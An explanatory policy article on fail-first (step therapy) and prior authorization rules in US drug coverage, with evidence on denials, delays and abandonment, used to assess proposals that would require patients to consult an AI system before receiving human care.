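# What fail-first rules in drug coverage show about requiring AI before human care

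## How fail-first rules and prior authorization work

Under step therapy, a payer covers a treatment only after the patient has tried one or more preferred treatments without success. Critics and many doctors call it "fail-first". It is one form of prior authorization, the broader rule that the payer must approve a drug or service before paying for it. The payer is an insurer, an employer's plan, or a public programme such as Medicare (mainly for Americans over 65) or Medicaid (for those on low incomes). Managed care organizations introduced step therapy in the 1980s to hold down drug spending, according to *Mitigating the Negative Impact of Step Therapy Policies and Nonmedical Switching* (Joy and Mire, 2020), a position paper for the American College of Physicians.

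*Step Therapy and Step Therapy Exceptions* (Westley, 2019), a review for the Washington State legislature, gives a neutral glossary of the other terms. A formulary is the list of drugs that a plan covers. The plan marks some of these drugs as preferred because of their efficacy, safety or cost; the non-preferred drugs also work but may cost more. Prior authorization requires the prescriber of certain drugs to show that the patient has the right diagnosis or meets some other criterion. In step therapy, the criterion is a failed trial of a preferred drug. An exception (or override) lets a patient skip that trial if she meets a stated condition. An appeal is a later request to reverse a refusal.

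### One prescription

Suppose a neurologist prescribes a branded migraine drug that has no generic version. She chooses it on clinical grounds and does not pay for it, which is roughly why payers want a say. The rules can affect even this initial choice. Salzbrenner, Scheier and Qiu (2025) note in *Prior Authorization of Medication and Its Influence on Provider Behavior* that prescribers have changed what they prescribe to avoid prior authorization. Counts of rejections leave out patients whose doctors choose an unrestricted drug for this reason.

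This patient takes the prescription to a pharmacy, and the pharmacist sends a claim to a pharmacy benefit manager, the company that runs the drug benefit for an insurer or employer. Benefit managers also design formularies and negotiate with manufacturers. The three largest handle nearly 80% of US prescriptions, according to Trilliant Health's *Pharmacy Utilization Management Expands as Nearly Half of Initially Rejected Prescriptions Go Unfilled* (2026). Joseph Levy of Johns Hopkins and colleagues examined 2 million first attempts, made between January 2018 and September 2024, to fill prescriptions for brand-name drugs without generic competitors. Plans paid 68.0% of these claims at once, according to HealthDay's *2018 to 2024 saw rise in insurance denials for brand name drugs* (2026). They rejected 14.8% because the drug was not on the formulary and 17.2% because they required prior authorization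 or step therapy first.

The pharmacist has to deliver the news but has no control over the coverage decision. The patient can wait, leave, or pay the full price, which for some specialty drugs is thousands of dollars a month.

If she waits, the neurologist's office sends the payer her diagnosis and treatment history, and a reviewer compares them with the plan's written criteria. The office can ask for an exception at the same time, for instance because the patient has already failed on the preferred drug. In the American Medical Association's latest survey, which Trilliant Health cites, practices reported an average of 40 prior authorization requests per physician per week, taking 13 hours of physician and staff time. The association lobbies against these rules, so it is not a neutral source.

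If the payer refuses, the patient starts the preferred drug. If it works, she has an effective treatment, usually at a lower copayment, and the payer saves the difference in price. The only obvious loser is the manufacturer of the branded drug. If it doesn't work, she has endured weeks of migraine or side effects, while the payer has bought a cheap drug and postponed buying an expensive one. The payer therefore risks much less on the trial than the patient.

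According to *Macular Degeneration Drug Prescribing Patterns After Step Therapy Introduction in Medicare Advantage*, a drug usually counts as having failed if the patient has a minimal clinical response, intolerance or an adverse event. The payer decides whether the neurologist's notes prove the failure she observed. This is likely to cause problems when a plan has not said how long a trial must last or how poor a response must be. Joy and Mire ask plans to define failure clearly, set a maximum length for each trial, and require no more than two drugs before the one the doctor first prescribed.

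After that, the payer approves the original drug, or the patient appeals or gives up. Appeals are rare, and their results vary. Insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, received nearly 53 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and denied 7.7% of them. Patients and doctors appealed only 11.5% of the denials, but 80.7% of those appeals succeeded, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. People presumably appeal the cases they expect to win, so this doesn't mean that four in five of all denials are wrong.

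If a Medicare Part D drug plan turns down a patient's appeal, she can take it to an independent reviewer. Between 2020 and 2025, these second-level appeals seldom succeeded for GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, according to *Reasons for and Outcomes of Medicare Part D Appeals for Denied GLP‐1 Receptor Agonist Claims*. By 2025, about half of the unsuccessful ones were for off-label uses, meaning uses the regulator has not approved, and an appeal is little help when the coverage rules exclude the use.

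Patients often give up. In Levy's data, nearly half of the rejected attempts led to no drug of the same class within 90 days. An abandoned prescription counts as a saving in the drug budget. An insurer that also covers hospital care may later pay for any consequences, but a stand-alone Medicare drug plan will not, because it insures only the drugs.

### How a drug becomes the first step

The payer, or the benefit manager acting for it, decides which drug comes first. According to Westley, step therapy typically applies to drug classes with several members of comparable efficacy, or with generic alternatives. Some public programmes choose fairly openly. In Washington's Medicaid programme, a committee recommends preferred drugs based on safety, efficacy and effectiveness, but not cost. Every non-preferred drug on the state's list then requires either step therapy or prior authorization.

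Commercial and Medicare drug plans also consider rebates, which are payments that manufacturers make after the sale and that plans and their benefit managers negotiate. *Issues and potential policy directions in Part D* (Suzuki and Fout, 2026), a briefing for the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, describes these payments. A plan that can require patients to try one drug first has bargaining power with manufacturers, which Joy and Mire list among the benefits of step therapy.

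A rebate can lead a plan to prefer a drug that costs the patient more. Suppose two equally good drugs have list prices of $500 and $450 a month, and the maker of the first pays back $150. The first drug then costs the plan's side $350, so it becomes the preferred drug despite its higher list price. A patient who owes 25% of the list price pays $125 a month for it instead of $112.50 for the other. The plan's saving may lower premiums for all members, including her, but she pays the extra $12.50 a month herself.

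Rebate contracts are confidential, so it is hard to establish how often rebates determine the order in which patients must try drugs. According to Trilliant Health, preferred status usually follows lower cost, though rebates can influence placement. Bio.News' *Rising denials by health insurance plans are harming patients* makes the complaint about rebates more forcefully, but its publisher is a trade group for biotechnology companies, some of which pay the rebates.

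There is better evidence that the steps often depart from medical guidance. A study of 17 large commercial plans, cited by Trilliant Health, found step therapy in 38.9% of coverage policies for specialty drugs. Of those protocols, 55.6% were stricter than clinical guidelines and 34.0% were consistent with them. *Characteristics of Prior Authorization Policies for New Drugs in Medicare Part D* reports a similar pattern. Of 109 new drugs eligible for Part D, 43 faced prior authorization criteria narrower than their approved labels in at least one of the largest plans in 2020.

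### What payers and critics argue

The payers' best argument is that when two drugs work about equally well and one costs far more, starting with the cheaper one saves money at little risk to the patient. Generics already make up 90% of Part D prescriptions, which Suzuki and Fout credit with restraining prices and premiums. Prior authorization can save money too. In one analysis of Part D that Trilliant Health describes, it lowered drug spending by $96 per beneficiary per year, against about $10 in administrative costs. However, half of the affected patients switched to a related drug and the other half filled no prescription, so only part of the saving came from cheaper treatment.

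Payers also cite safety. A review can catch a drug prescribed for the wrong condition, and older drugs often have longer safety records.

Payers also use these rules to control spending. Gross Part D spending rose 22% in 2025, to $351 billion, and a redesign of the benefit has shifted much more of the risk to the plans. Plans expect to bear 57% of spending (net of rebates) in 2026, up from 22% in 2024, which gives them a stronger reason to manage which drugs people use. Taxpayers and enrollees fund the plans, so they ultimately bear these costs and would also pay for the added spending if the rules were dropped. Federal law requires Medicaid to cover nearly every approved drug, so it cannot exclude a drug because it is expensive, and rules that restrict access are among the few tools it has to control spending.

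Critics reply that a payer writes its rule for a whole class of patients without knowing the individual patient. Their strongest example is patients who change insurers. In an Arthritis Foundation survey that Joy and Mire cite, nearly one in four of these patients had to repeat step therapy with the new carrier. The foundation is a patients' charity and not a neutral surveyor, so the exact share may be off. But even a few such cases support the critics' point, because doctors and insurers learn nothing new when the same drug fails the same patient again.

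Payers who defend prior authorization on clinical grounds also have to explain why they disagree so much about which care needs it. Gupta, Fein and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of prior authorization across insurers*, applied the 2021 rules of five Medicare Advantage insurers to the same body of care under traditional Medicare. At least one insurer would have required approval for 40% of the spending, but all five agreed on requiring it for only 12%.

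Restrictions on anti-nausea drugs, which many cancer patients take at home, also vary widely between plans. In *Prior Authorization, Quantity Limits, and Step Therapy for Patient-Administered Antiemetics*, Vu, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found that some Medicaid plans restricted every such drug and others restricted none. Nearly half of the plans they studied capped the quantity of generic ondansetron, a standard first-line treatment that costs about $16 for sixty tablets. Neither price nor safety seems to explain these caps.

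### How common the rules are

No single figure covers the whole market, because researchers count different things. MedPAC's *A Data Book* (2026), from the same Medicare commission, gives the share of drugs on a plan's formulary that carry a restriction, including quantity limits. Avalere Health's *Coverage and utilization management trends in the commercial market, 2016-2025* (2026) covers only brand-name drugs from a single manufacturer, in eight drug groups, and weights the result by enrollment. Levy and colleagues counted what happened at the pharmacy. In the table, exchange plans are plans people buy for themselves on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces.

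| Type of plan | What the figure counts | Share | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare, stand-alone drug plans | Formulary drugs with prior authorization, step therapy or quantity limits | 53% | 2026 | MedPAC |
| Medicare Advantage drug plans | Same | 55% | 2026 | MedPAC |
| Employer plans | Covered single-source brands with prior authorization or step therapy | 55% | 2025 | Avalere Health |
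| Exchange plans | Same | 70% | 2025 | Avalere Health |
| Medicaid managed care | First attempts to fill a single-source brand that ended in rejection | 49.8% | 2018–2024 | HealthDay |
| Exchange plans | Same | 48.7% | 2018–2024 | HealthDay |
| Medicare, stand-alone drug plans | Same | 24.0% | 2018–2024 | HealthDay |
| Medicare Advantage drug plans | Same | 19.8% | 2018–2024 | HealthDay |

The trend is upward on nearly every measure. In 2016, the share in the table was 41% for employer plans and 61% for exchange plans. Across all the plan types that Levy and colleagues studied, the share of first attempts rejected rose from 24.3% in 2018 to 40.7% in 2024. IQVIA's *Increasing payer control for commercial patients initiating branded medicines* (2026) reports a much higher rate, with commercial plans initially denying 70% of attempts to fill a new branded medicine in 2025. IQVIA, a data company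 whose clients include many drug makers, looked only at commercial insurance, included all branded medicines, and used a later year. Those differences may explain the gap, but the academic figure is safer to quote.

Step therapy on its own is harder to measure. In a 2018 survey of 273 managers of employer drug plans, which Westley cites, 86% used it somewhere in their benefit, but that figure shows little about how many drugs or patients step therapy affects. In a paper commissioned by an advocacy group critical of these rules, Avalere Health found that reported use of step therapy fell or held steady in all eight drug groups between 2016 and 2025. However, plans often write the step into their prior authorization criteria, where a search of the formulary will miss it. Patients' reports offer a rough check for one disease. *Healthcare Access for Patients With Inflammatory Bowel Disease in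 the United States*, a survey by the Crohn's & Colitis Foundation, found that 24.8% of people with a recent prescription for the disease said their insurer had made them try a different drug first.

In all of these cases, the patient has already seen a clinician, who has made a diagnosis, chosen a treatment and can argue with the payer for her. Some people now propose an AI-first requirement, under which a patient must use an AI system before a payer or health service will provide or pay for human care. What happens to patients when they must try an AI system instead of a drug, and must do so before they can see a clinician?

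## Deciding whether a rule makes AI a required first step

As of December 2026, no payer or public health system appears to have a binding AI-first requirement. The closest is a proposal from Germany's statutory health insurers that every patient with a new complaint start with a digital assessment. It is easier to confirm that no requirement exists in Medicare or Germany than among private insurers and employers, whose rules are often in plan documents that outsiders rarely see. A small plan, or a health service in another country, could have such a requirement without attracting notice.

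Labels are a poor guide here. An insurer can advertise an "AI front door" that nobody has to use, while a clinic with no announced AI policy can make it impossible to book without first answering a chatbot. Four questions are more useful:

1. Can the patient book a human without using the AI?
2. Does payment for human care depend on using it?
3. What does refusal cost the patient in money or waiting time?
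4. Who decides that the AI step has failed?

A rule makes AI a required first step if the patient cannot book human care without using the AI, or if the payer will not cover human care until she has used it. The penalty for refusing the AI matters most when the patient is formally free to choose either, because a large enough penalty makes human care unavailable in practice.

The requirement is harder to get out of if the payer, rather than the patient, decides whether the AI has failed. A patient who can get an appointment by saying that the chatbot isn't helping loses a few minutes. If the payer has to agree with her, she is in much the same position as the migraine patient whose payer judged whether her first drug had failed, and possibly a worse one, because no neurologist has examined her or written notes on her behalf.

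### Hard cases

The table applies the questions to five arrangements, plus Medicare's WISeR model, in which AI helps to review coverage requests.

| Arrangement | Book a human without the AI? | Payment depends on using it? | Cost of refusing | Who decides it has failed | AI-first requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional chatbot | Yes | No | None | The patient | No |
| AI intake form for everyone | No | Not directly | No appointment | The clinic or the software | Yes |
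| Lower copayment for AI visits | Yes | In part | The difference in copayment | The patient | Only if the difference is prohibitive |
| Online triage in the English NHS | Yes, if staff can book without the software's result | No | Perhaps a longer wait | Practice staff | Usually not |
| AI visit before a therapist is covered | Only at full price | Yes | The full price of therapy | Usually the payer | Yes |
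| WISeR | Yes | No | Does not arise | Does not arise | No |

The intake form is a requirement because nobody can book without it. How much this matters depends on the form's possible outcomes. If every patient gets an appointment and the software only determines how soon and with whom, the main danger is under-triage, where the software rates a case as less urgent than it is. If some patients get self-care advice instead of an appointment, the software has turned them away.

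Copayments are harder to classify. If a plan charges nothing for an AI session and $40 for a therapist, twelve sessions with the therapist cost a patient $480 more than twelve with the AI. For a well-paid patient this is an ordinary price difference, like the one between a generic and a brand-name drug, but it may make the therapist unaffordable for someone on a low wage. No dollar amount separates an optional AI from a required one for every patient. A payer that calls its AI optional should at least publish the differences in cost and waiting time between the AI and a therapist, and find out how many of its members could not afford the extra cost or wait that long.

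The test of whether a rule makes AI a required first step is whether the patient can reach a human who is free to decide without the software's result. A telephone line alone doesn't guarantee that. General practices in England have had to keep an online request form open throughout weekday working hours since October 2025, and patients can still phone or walk in. But in some practices the receptionist types the caller's answers into the same form. No AI is involved if staff then read the forms and decide, but if software ranks them, the caller has gone through the AI too.

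An insurance rule that covers therapy only after an AI visit is the clearest case of making AI a required first step, even though the patient may still pay for a therapist herself. Patients under step therapy may also buy the branded drug at full price, but people still consider step therapy a requirement.

### AI that reviews the doctor's request

WISeR, short for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction, began in six states in January 2026. It extends prior authorization to certain services in traditional Medicare, which mostly hasn't required it. After a doctor sees the patient and recommends a procedure, a technology company uses AI to help check the request against Medicare's coverage rules. The patient never uses the software and doesn't need permission to see the doctor.

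Patients have reported delayed care and more denials under the model, according to Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*. Those reports are a reason to worry about prior authorization done with AI, but they provide very little evidence about what happens when a patient has to consult an AI before she can see anyone.

Much of the public argument about AI and insurance concerns this reviewing role. The AI tools developers most commonly offer insurers are for utilization review, the process of deciding whether to pay for what a doctor recommends, according to Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance*. KLRD's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), a briefing for the Kansas legislature, cites a survey of companies that sell individual major medical insurance, in which 68% were using or exploring AI to approve prior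 authorization requests and 12% to deny them.

The distinction matters for anyone writing safeguards. New state laws mostly require a human to sign off before a denial takes effect, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision*. That protects a patient whose doctor has submitted a request, but it would do little for a patient who gives up on a mandatory chatbot, because there is no request to deny.

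A payer could also combine the two uses by requiring an AI visit and then having a second system judge from the transcript whether the visit failed. The plan would then need both kinds of safeguard.

### American proposals

The American proposals come from commentators and companies with something to sell, and no payer appears to have adopted them. The most direct one, which Lance Eliot discussed in a January 2026 Forbes column, would make AI a mandatory gatekeeper to mental health care. Any rule that made patients go through an AI before they could see a therapist would be an AI-first requirement.

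In *Digital Step Therapy*, Lakhan (2025) makes a more developed case for a milder approach, in which patients would try a prescription digital therapeutic before more intensive or costly care. A prescription digital therapeutic is software that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized as a treatment. Lakhan works for Click Therapeutics, which makes the product in his main example, so his employer would gain if payers adopted the idea.

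That example is migraine prevention, where adults with episodic migraine would begin with CT-132, a smartphone treatment that the FDA authorized in April 2025. They would keep taking their usual drugs for acute attacks, and the app would track their headache days, disability and quality of life. Patients who improved only partly could add a preventive drug. Those who had little or no benefit after 12 weeks, or who got worse, would move to advanced therapies. A patient whose neurologist wanted to start her on a newer drug immediately might have to use the app for up to three months first.

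Lakhan warns that a rigid version of this approach would repeat the problems of fail-first drug rules. He adds that payers might rank digital therapeutics by preference instead of evidence, since few trials compare them with each other. He wants clinicians to be able to override a step, using codes that the payer's systems recognize. He also wants first-step software to work for people with slow internet connections, disabilities or limited literacy.

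His own example is weaker than these principles. He cites a 2024 statement by the American Headache Society that CGRP inhibitors, a newer class of migraine drug, should be a first-line option for prevention, without requiring patients to fail on older, non-specific drugs first. Requiring a 12-week software trial would add a hurdle at roughly the point where the society had just argued for removing one. The FDA also authorized CT-132 for use alongside migraine drugs, which is a good reason to offer it early but doesn't justify withholding a drug until the software has failed.

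Digital step therapy is ordinary step therapy with software in place of the cheaper drug, and under the four questions it is not an AI-first requirement. A clinician has to prescribe the software, so the patient has already seen one, and a digital therapeutic doesn't have to contain any AI.

The phrase "AI-first payer" has yet another meaning. *Reimagining the Front Door* (Sharma, 2026) argues that insurers have spent a decade making it easier for members to reach them without improving the decisions that follow. Avantika Sharma, who heads the healthcare business at the technology company Brillio, proposes software that works out what a member wants and then acts on it across claims, authorizations and care coordination. Her strongest evidence is the cost of the present arrangement. The American Hospital Association estimates that hospitals spent $43 billion in 2025 trying to collect money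 that insurers already owed them. The association lobbies for hospitals, but even a much smaller figure would support her point about waste. An insurer could build everything she describes and still let members book a doctor as they do now.

### The German proposal

Germany's proposals matter more because payers are making them and the government is planning a related reform. The governing coalition has agreed to create a primary care system that would steer patients more firmly towards the right level of care. In a ministry statement, the health minister, Nina Warken, called a reliable digital or telephone first assessment an essential part of that system (BMG, 2026).

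*Primärversorgung jetzt gestalten* (2026), from GKV-Spitzenverband, the national association of statutory insurers, proposes that patients use a "navigation tool" for every new complaint. The tool would estimate what care a patient needs and how urgently. She could use it by app, on the web, by phone or at a practice. It might send her to a primary care practice, a specialist or an emergency department, recommend a digital service or self-treatment, or find that she needs no care that the statutory insurers cover. In some cases it could handle the request alone, for instance by issuing a repeat prescription. Its assessment of the right level of care would be binding in principle, even for emergency departments.

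On the first of the four questions, the patient could walk into a practice, where having a person in the room would help a good deal if she were confused or frightened, but the staff would still put her answers through the same tool. Her access to specialists would also depend on the tool, since she would normally need a referral from it or from the practice. The association's section on the tool describes no procedure for overruling a result, although the words "in principle" leave room for exceptions.

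The consequences of refusing the assessment are undecided. In *Bedarfsgerecht versorgt*, an article in a regional medical journal, Korzilius (2026) asks whether patients who follow the new rules should get a bonus, and whether those who go straight to a doctor should pay a penalty. A small bonus would leave the assessment optional in practice, but a large penalty would make it compulsory for poorer patients, even if the law called it voluntary.

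So the German plan would create a required first step. Whether that step would be AI depends on the software, which the association's section on the tool does not specify. TK's *Digital vor ambulant vor stationär* ("digital before outpatient before inpatient"), a position paper from one of the largest statutory insurers, also demands a binding first assessment. It calls for a single instrument with a standardized algorithm that gives unambiguous and reproducible results, and suggests building on the structured questionnaire that Germany's appointment service already uses. A fixed questionnaire fits that description more easily than a chatbot. The difference hardly matters to a patient whom the tool wrongly sends home, so the safeguards should cover both kinds of tool.

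The government's own plan is vaguer. A draft digital health law from spring 2026 includes a standardized first assessment and appointment booking through the electronic patient record, according to heise online's *GeDIG draft law*. In AOK (2026), another large group of statutory insurers complains that the draft barely explains when, where and how patients could use the system, beyond providing for phone access and use on providers' premises. The family doctors' association objects instead that the digital assessment as planned would not make care any better organized, according to Hausärztinnen- und Hausärzteverband (2026). Family doctors would lose some control over who reaches a specialist, so they have an interest in the outcome, as the insurers do.

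### Products already in use

American payers are moving towards paying for AI care and using AI to steer people, but without requiring it. In November 2026, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, published a roadmap for AI in clinical care. It proposes outcome-based payments for AI-enabled prevention, screening and management of chronic disease. *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026) notes that this could make AI the first point of contact in some settings, but that the administration has been careful not to mandate it. One likely way to make these payments is through ACCESS, a ten-year Medicare model that pays digital health companies for patients' outcomes instead of for each service (Landi, 2026, *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions*).

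Private insurers use AI mainly to make recommendations. Aetna's Care Paths tool suggests health and wellness programmes suited to a member's conditions. Sun Life uses AI-powered navigation to find members with cancer and other expensive illnesses and connect them with clinical trials before the largest bills arrive. According to PYMNTS, Sun Life credits its AI and digital tools, together with other cost controls, with saving it and its employer clients more than $68 million in 2025. That total doesn't separate the AI's savings from the rest.

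Outside insurance, the ring maker Oura announced in November that it planned to buy Counsel Health, an AI-based primary care company. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *AI is coming for primary care*, presents the deal as a bet that AI will become a new entry point to health care. Customers who choose to start with AI are not under an AI-first requirement, but employees would be if their employer bought the service and paid for doctor visits only for those who had used it first.

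That last change would take only a line or two in a plan document. A payer can hardly require a service it doesn't cover, so the current push to pay for AI care removes one practical obstacle to a mandate, even though a mandate isn't CMS's aim.

### The argument from shortage

Supporters of an AI step have a better argument than cost: many places have no clinician to see. Mehmet Oz, who heads CMS, made this point about rural America at a conference in March 2026. The government is putting $50 billion into rural health over five years, but people don't move there because of the funding. "I can't buy mental health practitioners. They don't live there," he said, according to Fierce Healthcare's *At HIMSS26, Dr. Oz, CMS officials push agentic AI adoption* (2026). For a depressed patient in such an area, the alternative to an AI system may be a wait of several months or no care at all, in which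 case it would be unfair to compare the AI with a good therapist.

NASMHPD's *Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health Services*, written on behalf of state mental health agencies, points out that AI tools are available at any hour, have no waiting list and usually cost little. People can also use them anonymously, which may matter in a small town where neighbors would recognize their car outside the clinic. The CMS roadmap makes the related argument that the risks of AI should be weighed against the delays and errors patients already face.

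All of this supports offering AI, but requiring it needs a further argument, which supporters base on the fact that clinicians' time is shared. A patient who takes an appointment for a problem that software could have settled leaves a sicker patient waiting longer. The first patient has no way of knowing this and little reason to act on it. The system already rations care, often in favour of people who are persistent or well connected, and a common first assessment could ration it by need instead. German insurers make a similar argument in BKK Dachverband's *Digitale Ersteinschätzung* (2026), which calls for a standardized first assessment and for access based strictly on urgency and need.

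Supporters might not be content with a voluntary scheme because too few patients may use it. Suppose a clinic can take 100 new patients a month and 150 apply, so its waiting list grows by 50 a month. If all 150 use an AI system first and it resolves the problem for a third of them, 100 remain and the list stops growing. If the AI is optional and only 60 people try it, it resolves 20 cases and the list still grows by 30 a month. Low uptake is a realistic worry, since only 31% of Medicare beneficiaries aged 65 and over trust AI a great deal or a fair amount to use their medical records and give them personalized advice, according to a KFF survey cited by Fierce Healthcare.

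The argument is strong where there is a real shortage, but a national rule would also bind patients whose local therapists have openings. A payer that relies on this argument should therefore limit the requirement to services and areas where waits exceed a stated length, and lift it when waits fall below that length. The requirement could also prolong the shortage, because a payer that can count a chatbot as access has less reason to recruit therapists. Roy Perlis, a psychiatrist at Massachusetts General Hospital, has warned in JAMA Psychiatry that chatbots and algorithms for sorting patients may reduce access to human care, according to TribeMD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Potential Transformation of Mental Health* (2026).

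The example also assumes that the AI works as well for people required to use it as for those who chose it. The 50 patients counted as no longer needing the clinic may have recovered or given up, and the waiting list would look the same either way.

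## Estimating delay and abandonment

Researchers can fairly easily use pharmacy records to count the patients who never get a drug after a payer rejects the first claim. It is harder to estimate how many would have taken it if the payer had paid. Some people leave prescriptions unfilled under any plan because they feel better, fear the side effects or cannot afford the copayment. To measure how much abandonment a rule causes, a researcher needs a comparison group of similar patients who do not face the rule.

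### A lottery among Medicare drug plans

Medicare creates such groups by accident. About 30% of its beneficiaries get an extra subsidy for a drug plan because their incomes are low. If one of them doesn't choose a plan, Medicare assigns her one at random from those in her region whose premium the subsidy covers in full. If that plan later leaves the market or raises its premium above the subsidy, Medicare usually assigns her another at random. In *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy*, Brot, Burn and colleagues (2024) used Medicare's records for 2007 to 2015 to study people who had been reassigned this way.

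The draw in New York in 2009 included nine plans. Six covered the cholesterol drug Lipitor, and two of those six required authorization for it. If people chose their own plans, those who wanted Lipitor would avoid those two, and a simple comparison of the plans' members would confuse this preference with an effect of the rule. Under random assignment, the members of each plan should be alike on average, so if fewer people take Lipitor in the two restrictive plans, the restriction is the likely cause.

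About 9% of people left the plan Medicare had picked for them, some perhaps because it restricted a drug they wanted. Brot and colleagues therefore compared people by the plan Medicare assigned, whether or not they stayed in it, and scaled up the difference to account for those who left. In the simplest case, this means dividing the difference by 0.91. They also checked that the lottery had worked, and found that assignment to a plan that restricted a drug did not predict a patient's age, sex, race or illnesses, or whether she had taken the drug the year before.

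A lottery cannot rule out every other explanation, because a plan that restricts a drug might also discourage its use in other ways, such as by charging a high copayment. Price can hardly explain these results, though, because these patients pay very little for any covered drug (at most $3.90 for a brand-name drug in 2020). The estimates also held up when the researchers adjusted for general differences between plans. A more serious limitation is that the researchers counted step therapy and other prior authorization together, because plans apply them in similar ways. Fail-first rules alone could therefore have larger or smaller effects.

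Restrictions cut the share of people who used a drug during the year by 26.9% (26.8% in an earlier version of *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy*). About half of the people who went without the restricted drug took another drug in the same class, and the rest took none.

Suppose 1,000 people would use a drug if their plan covered it without restriction. Under a restriction, 731 of them still get it at some point in the year and 269 do not. The payer intends the rule to move patients to a cheaper treatment, and about 134 of the 269 do take a related drug. The other 135 or so get no treatment, though some of them may be no worse off.

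The 731 include anyone who eventually got the drug, even after months of waiting. The days' supply that people collected fell by 33.8%, more than the number of users did. Dividing 0.662 by 0.731 gives about 0.91, so the people who still used the drug collected roughly 9% less of it over the year. Late starts could explain that gap, but so could patients stopping early.

### Who goes without, and what the payer saves

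The restrictions mostly kept new patients from starting a drug and had less effect on people who had taken it the year before. They also had less effect in drug classes that tend to have large benefits, such as anticoagulants and antipsychotics, so the paperwork may filter out some of the less valuable prescriptions. Sicker patients usually found a substitute. Related drugs replaced 78.6% of the lost use among people with five or more chronic conditions, compared with 37.9% among people with none.

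Less reassuringly, use fell proportionally more among non-white patients, which is hard to defend on clinical grounds. It also fell slightly more for drugs that NICE, Britain's cost-effectiveness agency, recommends more strongly, though that comparison is too imprecise to support a conclusion.

Brot and colleagues suggest that this kind of paperwork is more likely to select the right patients because the doctor's form contains clinical information. Studies of hurdles that people must clear by themselves have tended to find that these hurdles screen out valuable uses. An AI-first requirement would make the patient clear the hurdle herself, before any doctor has written anything about her.

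The financial effect is easier to judge. This is the analysis that Trilliant Health describes. In the researchers' simulation, the rules lowered yearly spending on restricted drugs by $112 per beneficiary and raised spending on other drugs by about $16, a saving of $96 against about $10 of paperwork. The saving is an average over the whole group, including people who never ran into a restriction. The paperwork estimate uses other researchers' figures for the cost of a request and covers work by doctors' offices and payers, but not patients' time on the phone. Even if the true cost of paperwork were several times higher, the rules would still have saved money.

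A net saving of $86 is worthwhile only if the drugs that people gave up were worth less than that to them. To value those drugs, Brot and colleagues measured how drug use changed among similar people who had just joined the subsidy programme, which made their drugs almost free. If authorization deters exactly the patients who value a drug least, the loss is about $56 per beneficiary per year, which is less than the saving, but if it deters patients at random, the loss is about $207 and exceeds the saving.

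The savings also depend on which drugs are restricted. Payers in these years mostly restricted expensive drugs that few people took, so the paperwork cost little compared with the savings. When the researchers simulated requiring authorization for every drug, the extra paperwork cost more than the extra restrictions saved. The $96 figure is therefore weak evidence for a rule that would cover every patient or every complaint.

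### After the pharmacy rejects a claim

The lottery study gives the best estimate of how many people a restriction deters, but it gives little information on how long the others wait. Wang, Levy and colleagues used pharmacy claims to follow individual prescriptions in a study published in JAMA Health Forum. It covered 205,896 prescriptions that ran into an authorization requirement in 2024, all for branded drugs with no generic equivalent. Payers eventually approved 54% of these, but only 7% on the same day, according to AJMC's *Treatment Delays, Denials More Common in Prescriptions Initially Rejected* (2026). The other 46% ended in rejection, 27% within a day and 19% later.

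A prescription that is rejected for good within a day probably received little review, since a review usually takes one to five business days. Software may have refused some of these requests at once. In other cases, probably nobody sent the paperwork, so the pharmacy's initial rejection stood.

This helps explain how insurers can report high approval rates while many patients go without treatment. Medicare Advantage insurers approved more than nine in ten requests in 2024, but a request that no one submits does not count as a denial. Brot and colleagues likewise say their results refute the idea that authorization does not reduce drug use when approval rates are high.

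Approval rates also varied by payer and patient. Medicaid patients got same-day decisions slightly more often than Medicare patients, but were approved less often (48% of cases, compared with 60%). Patients with several conditions were approved less often than those with one (51%, compared with 57%). We cannot tell which of these gaps are unfair without knowing whether each prescription was appropriate.

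The larger study by Levy and colleagues covered 2 million first attempts to fill a branded prescription and followed patients for 90 days after a rejection. In that time, 39% got the original drug and 13% got another from the same class, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Insurance Denials For Brand-Name Prescription Drugs Rose Sharply From 2018 To 2024* (2026). The other 48.4% got neither. Patients who did start treatment began an average of 12.2 days after the rejection, HealthDay reports, a delay that seems tolerable partly because the average excludes everyone who never started.

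Levy and colleagues' 48.4% does not measure the share of patients who give up because of a coverage rule, because they have no comparison group and cannot subtract the patients who would have given up anyway. Their percentage also covers only people whose claim had already been rejected, whereas the lottery study's 135 in 1,000 is out of everyone who would have used the drug. Some of the rejections were for drugs that the plan did not cover at all. Their database also omits prescriptions that patients filled at a pharmacy outside it or paid for in some other way. The result depends on the mix of drugs too, since plans rejected 85% of first attempts for the GLP-1 group of weight-loss drugs but only 6.7% for oral anticoagulants.

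Levy told The Baltimore Banner that some of these patients may not have needed the drug, while others may have given up "because it was a hassle." He added that going without it was probably bad for the patient at least some of the time.

IQVIA's *Increasing Payer Control for Medicare Patients Initiating Branded Medicines* (2026) reports that plans approved about half of initially denied attempts within 30 days, and only another 4% to 9% over the rest of the year. The share of all new attempts not approved within a year rose only from 13% in 2021 to 14% in 2024, even though initial rejections became more common. In Medicare, the additional rejections therefore seem to have delayed approval more than they prevented it. The figures also suggest that an unresolved request needs attention in its first month, because few are approved after that.

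### Waiting for heart failure drugs

Averages over many drugs can hide what happens with one that a patient badly needs. *Prior Authorization Requirements and Prescription Fill Patterns Among Patients With Heart Failure* (Mukhopadhyay, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) followed 2,183 patients at a large academic health system in New York who received a new prescription for an ARNI, an SGLT2 inhibitor or both between April 2021 and April 2023. Both kinds of drug reduce deaths from heart failure. Payers required authorization for 12.2% of the patients prescribed an ARNI and 14.3% of those prescribed an SGLT2 inhibitor.

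Patients who needed authorization took about three times as long to fill an ARNI prescription and 6.75 times as long to fill one for an SGLT2 inhibitor. They were also 2.23 times as likely never to fill the SGLT2 prescription. The 95% confidence interval for that last figure runs from 1.37 to 3.65, so the size of the effect is uncertain but its direction is fairly clear.

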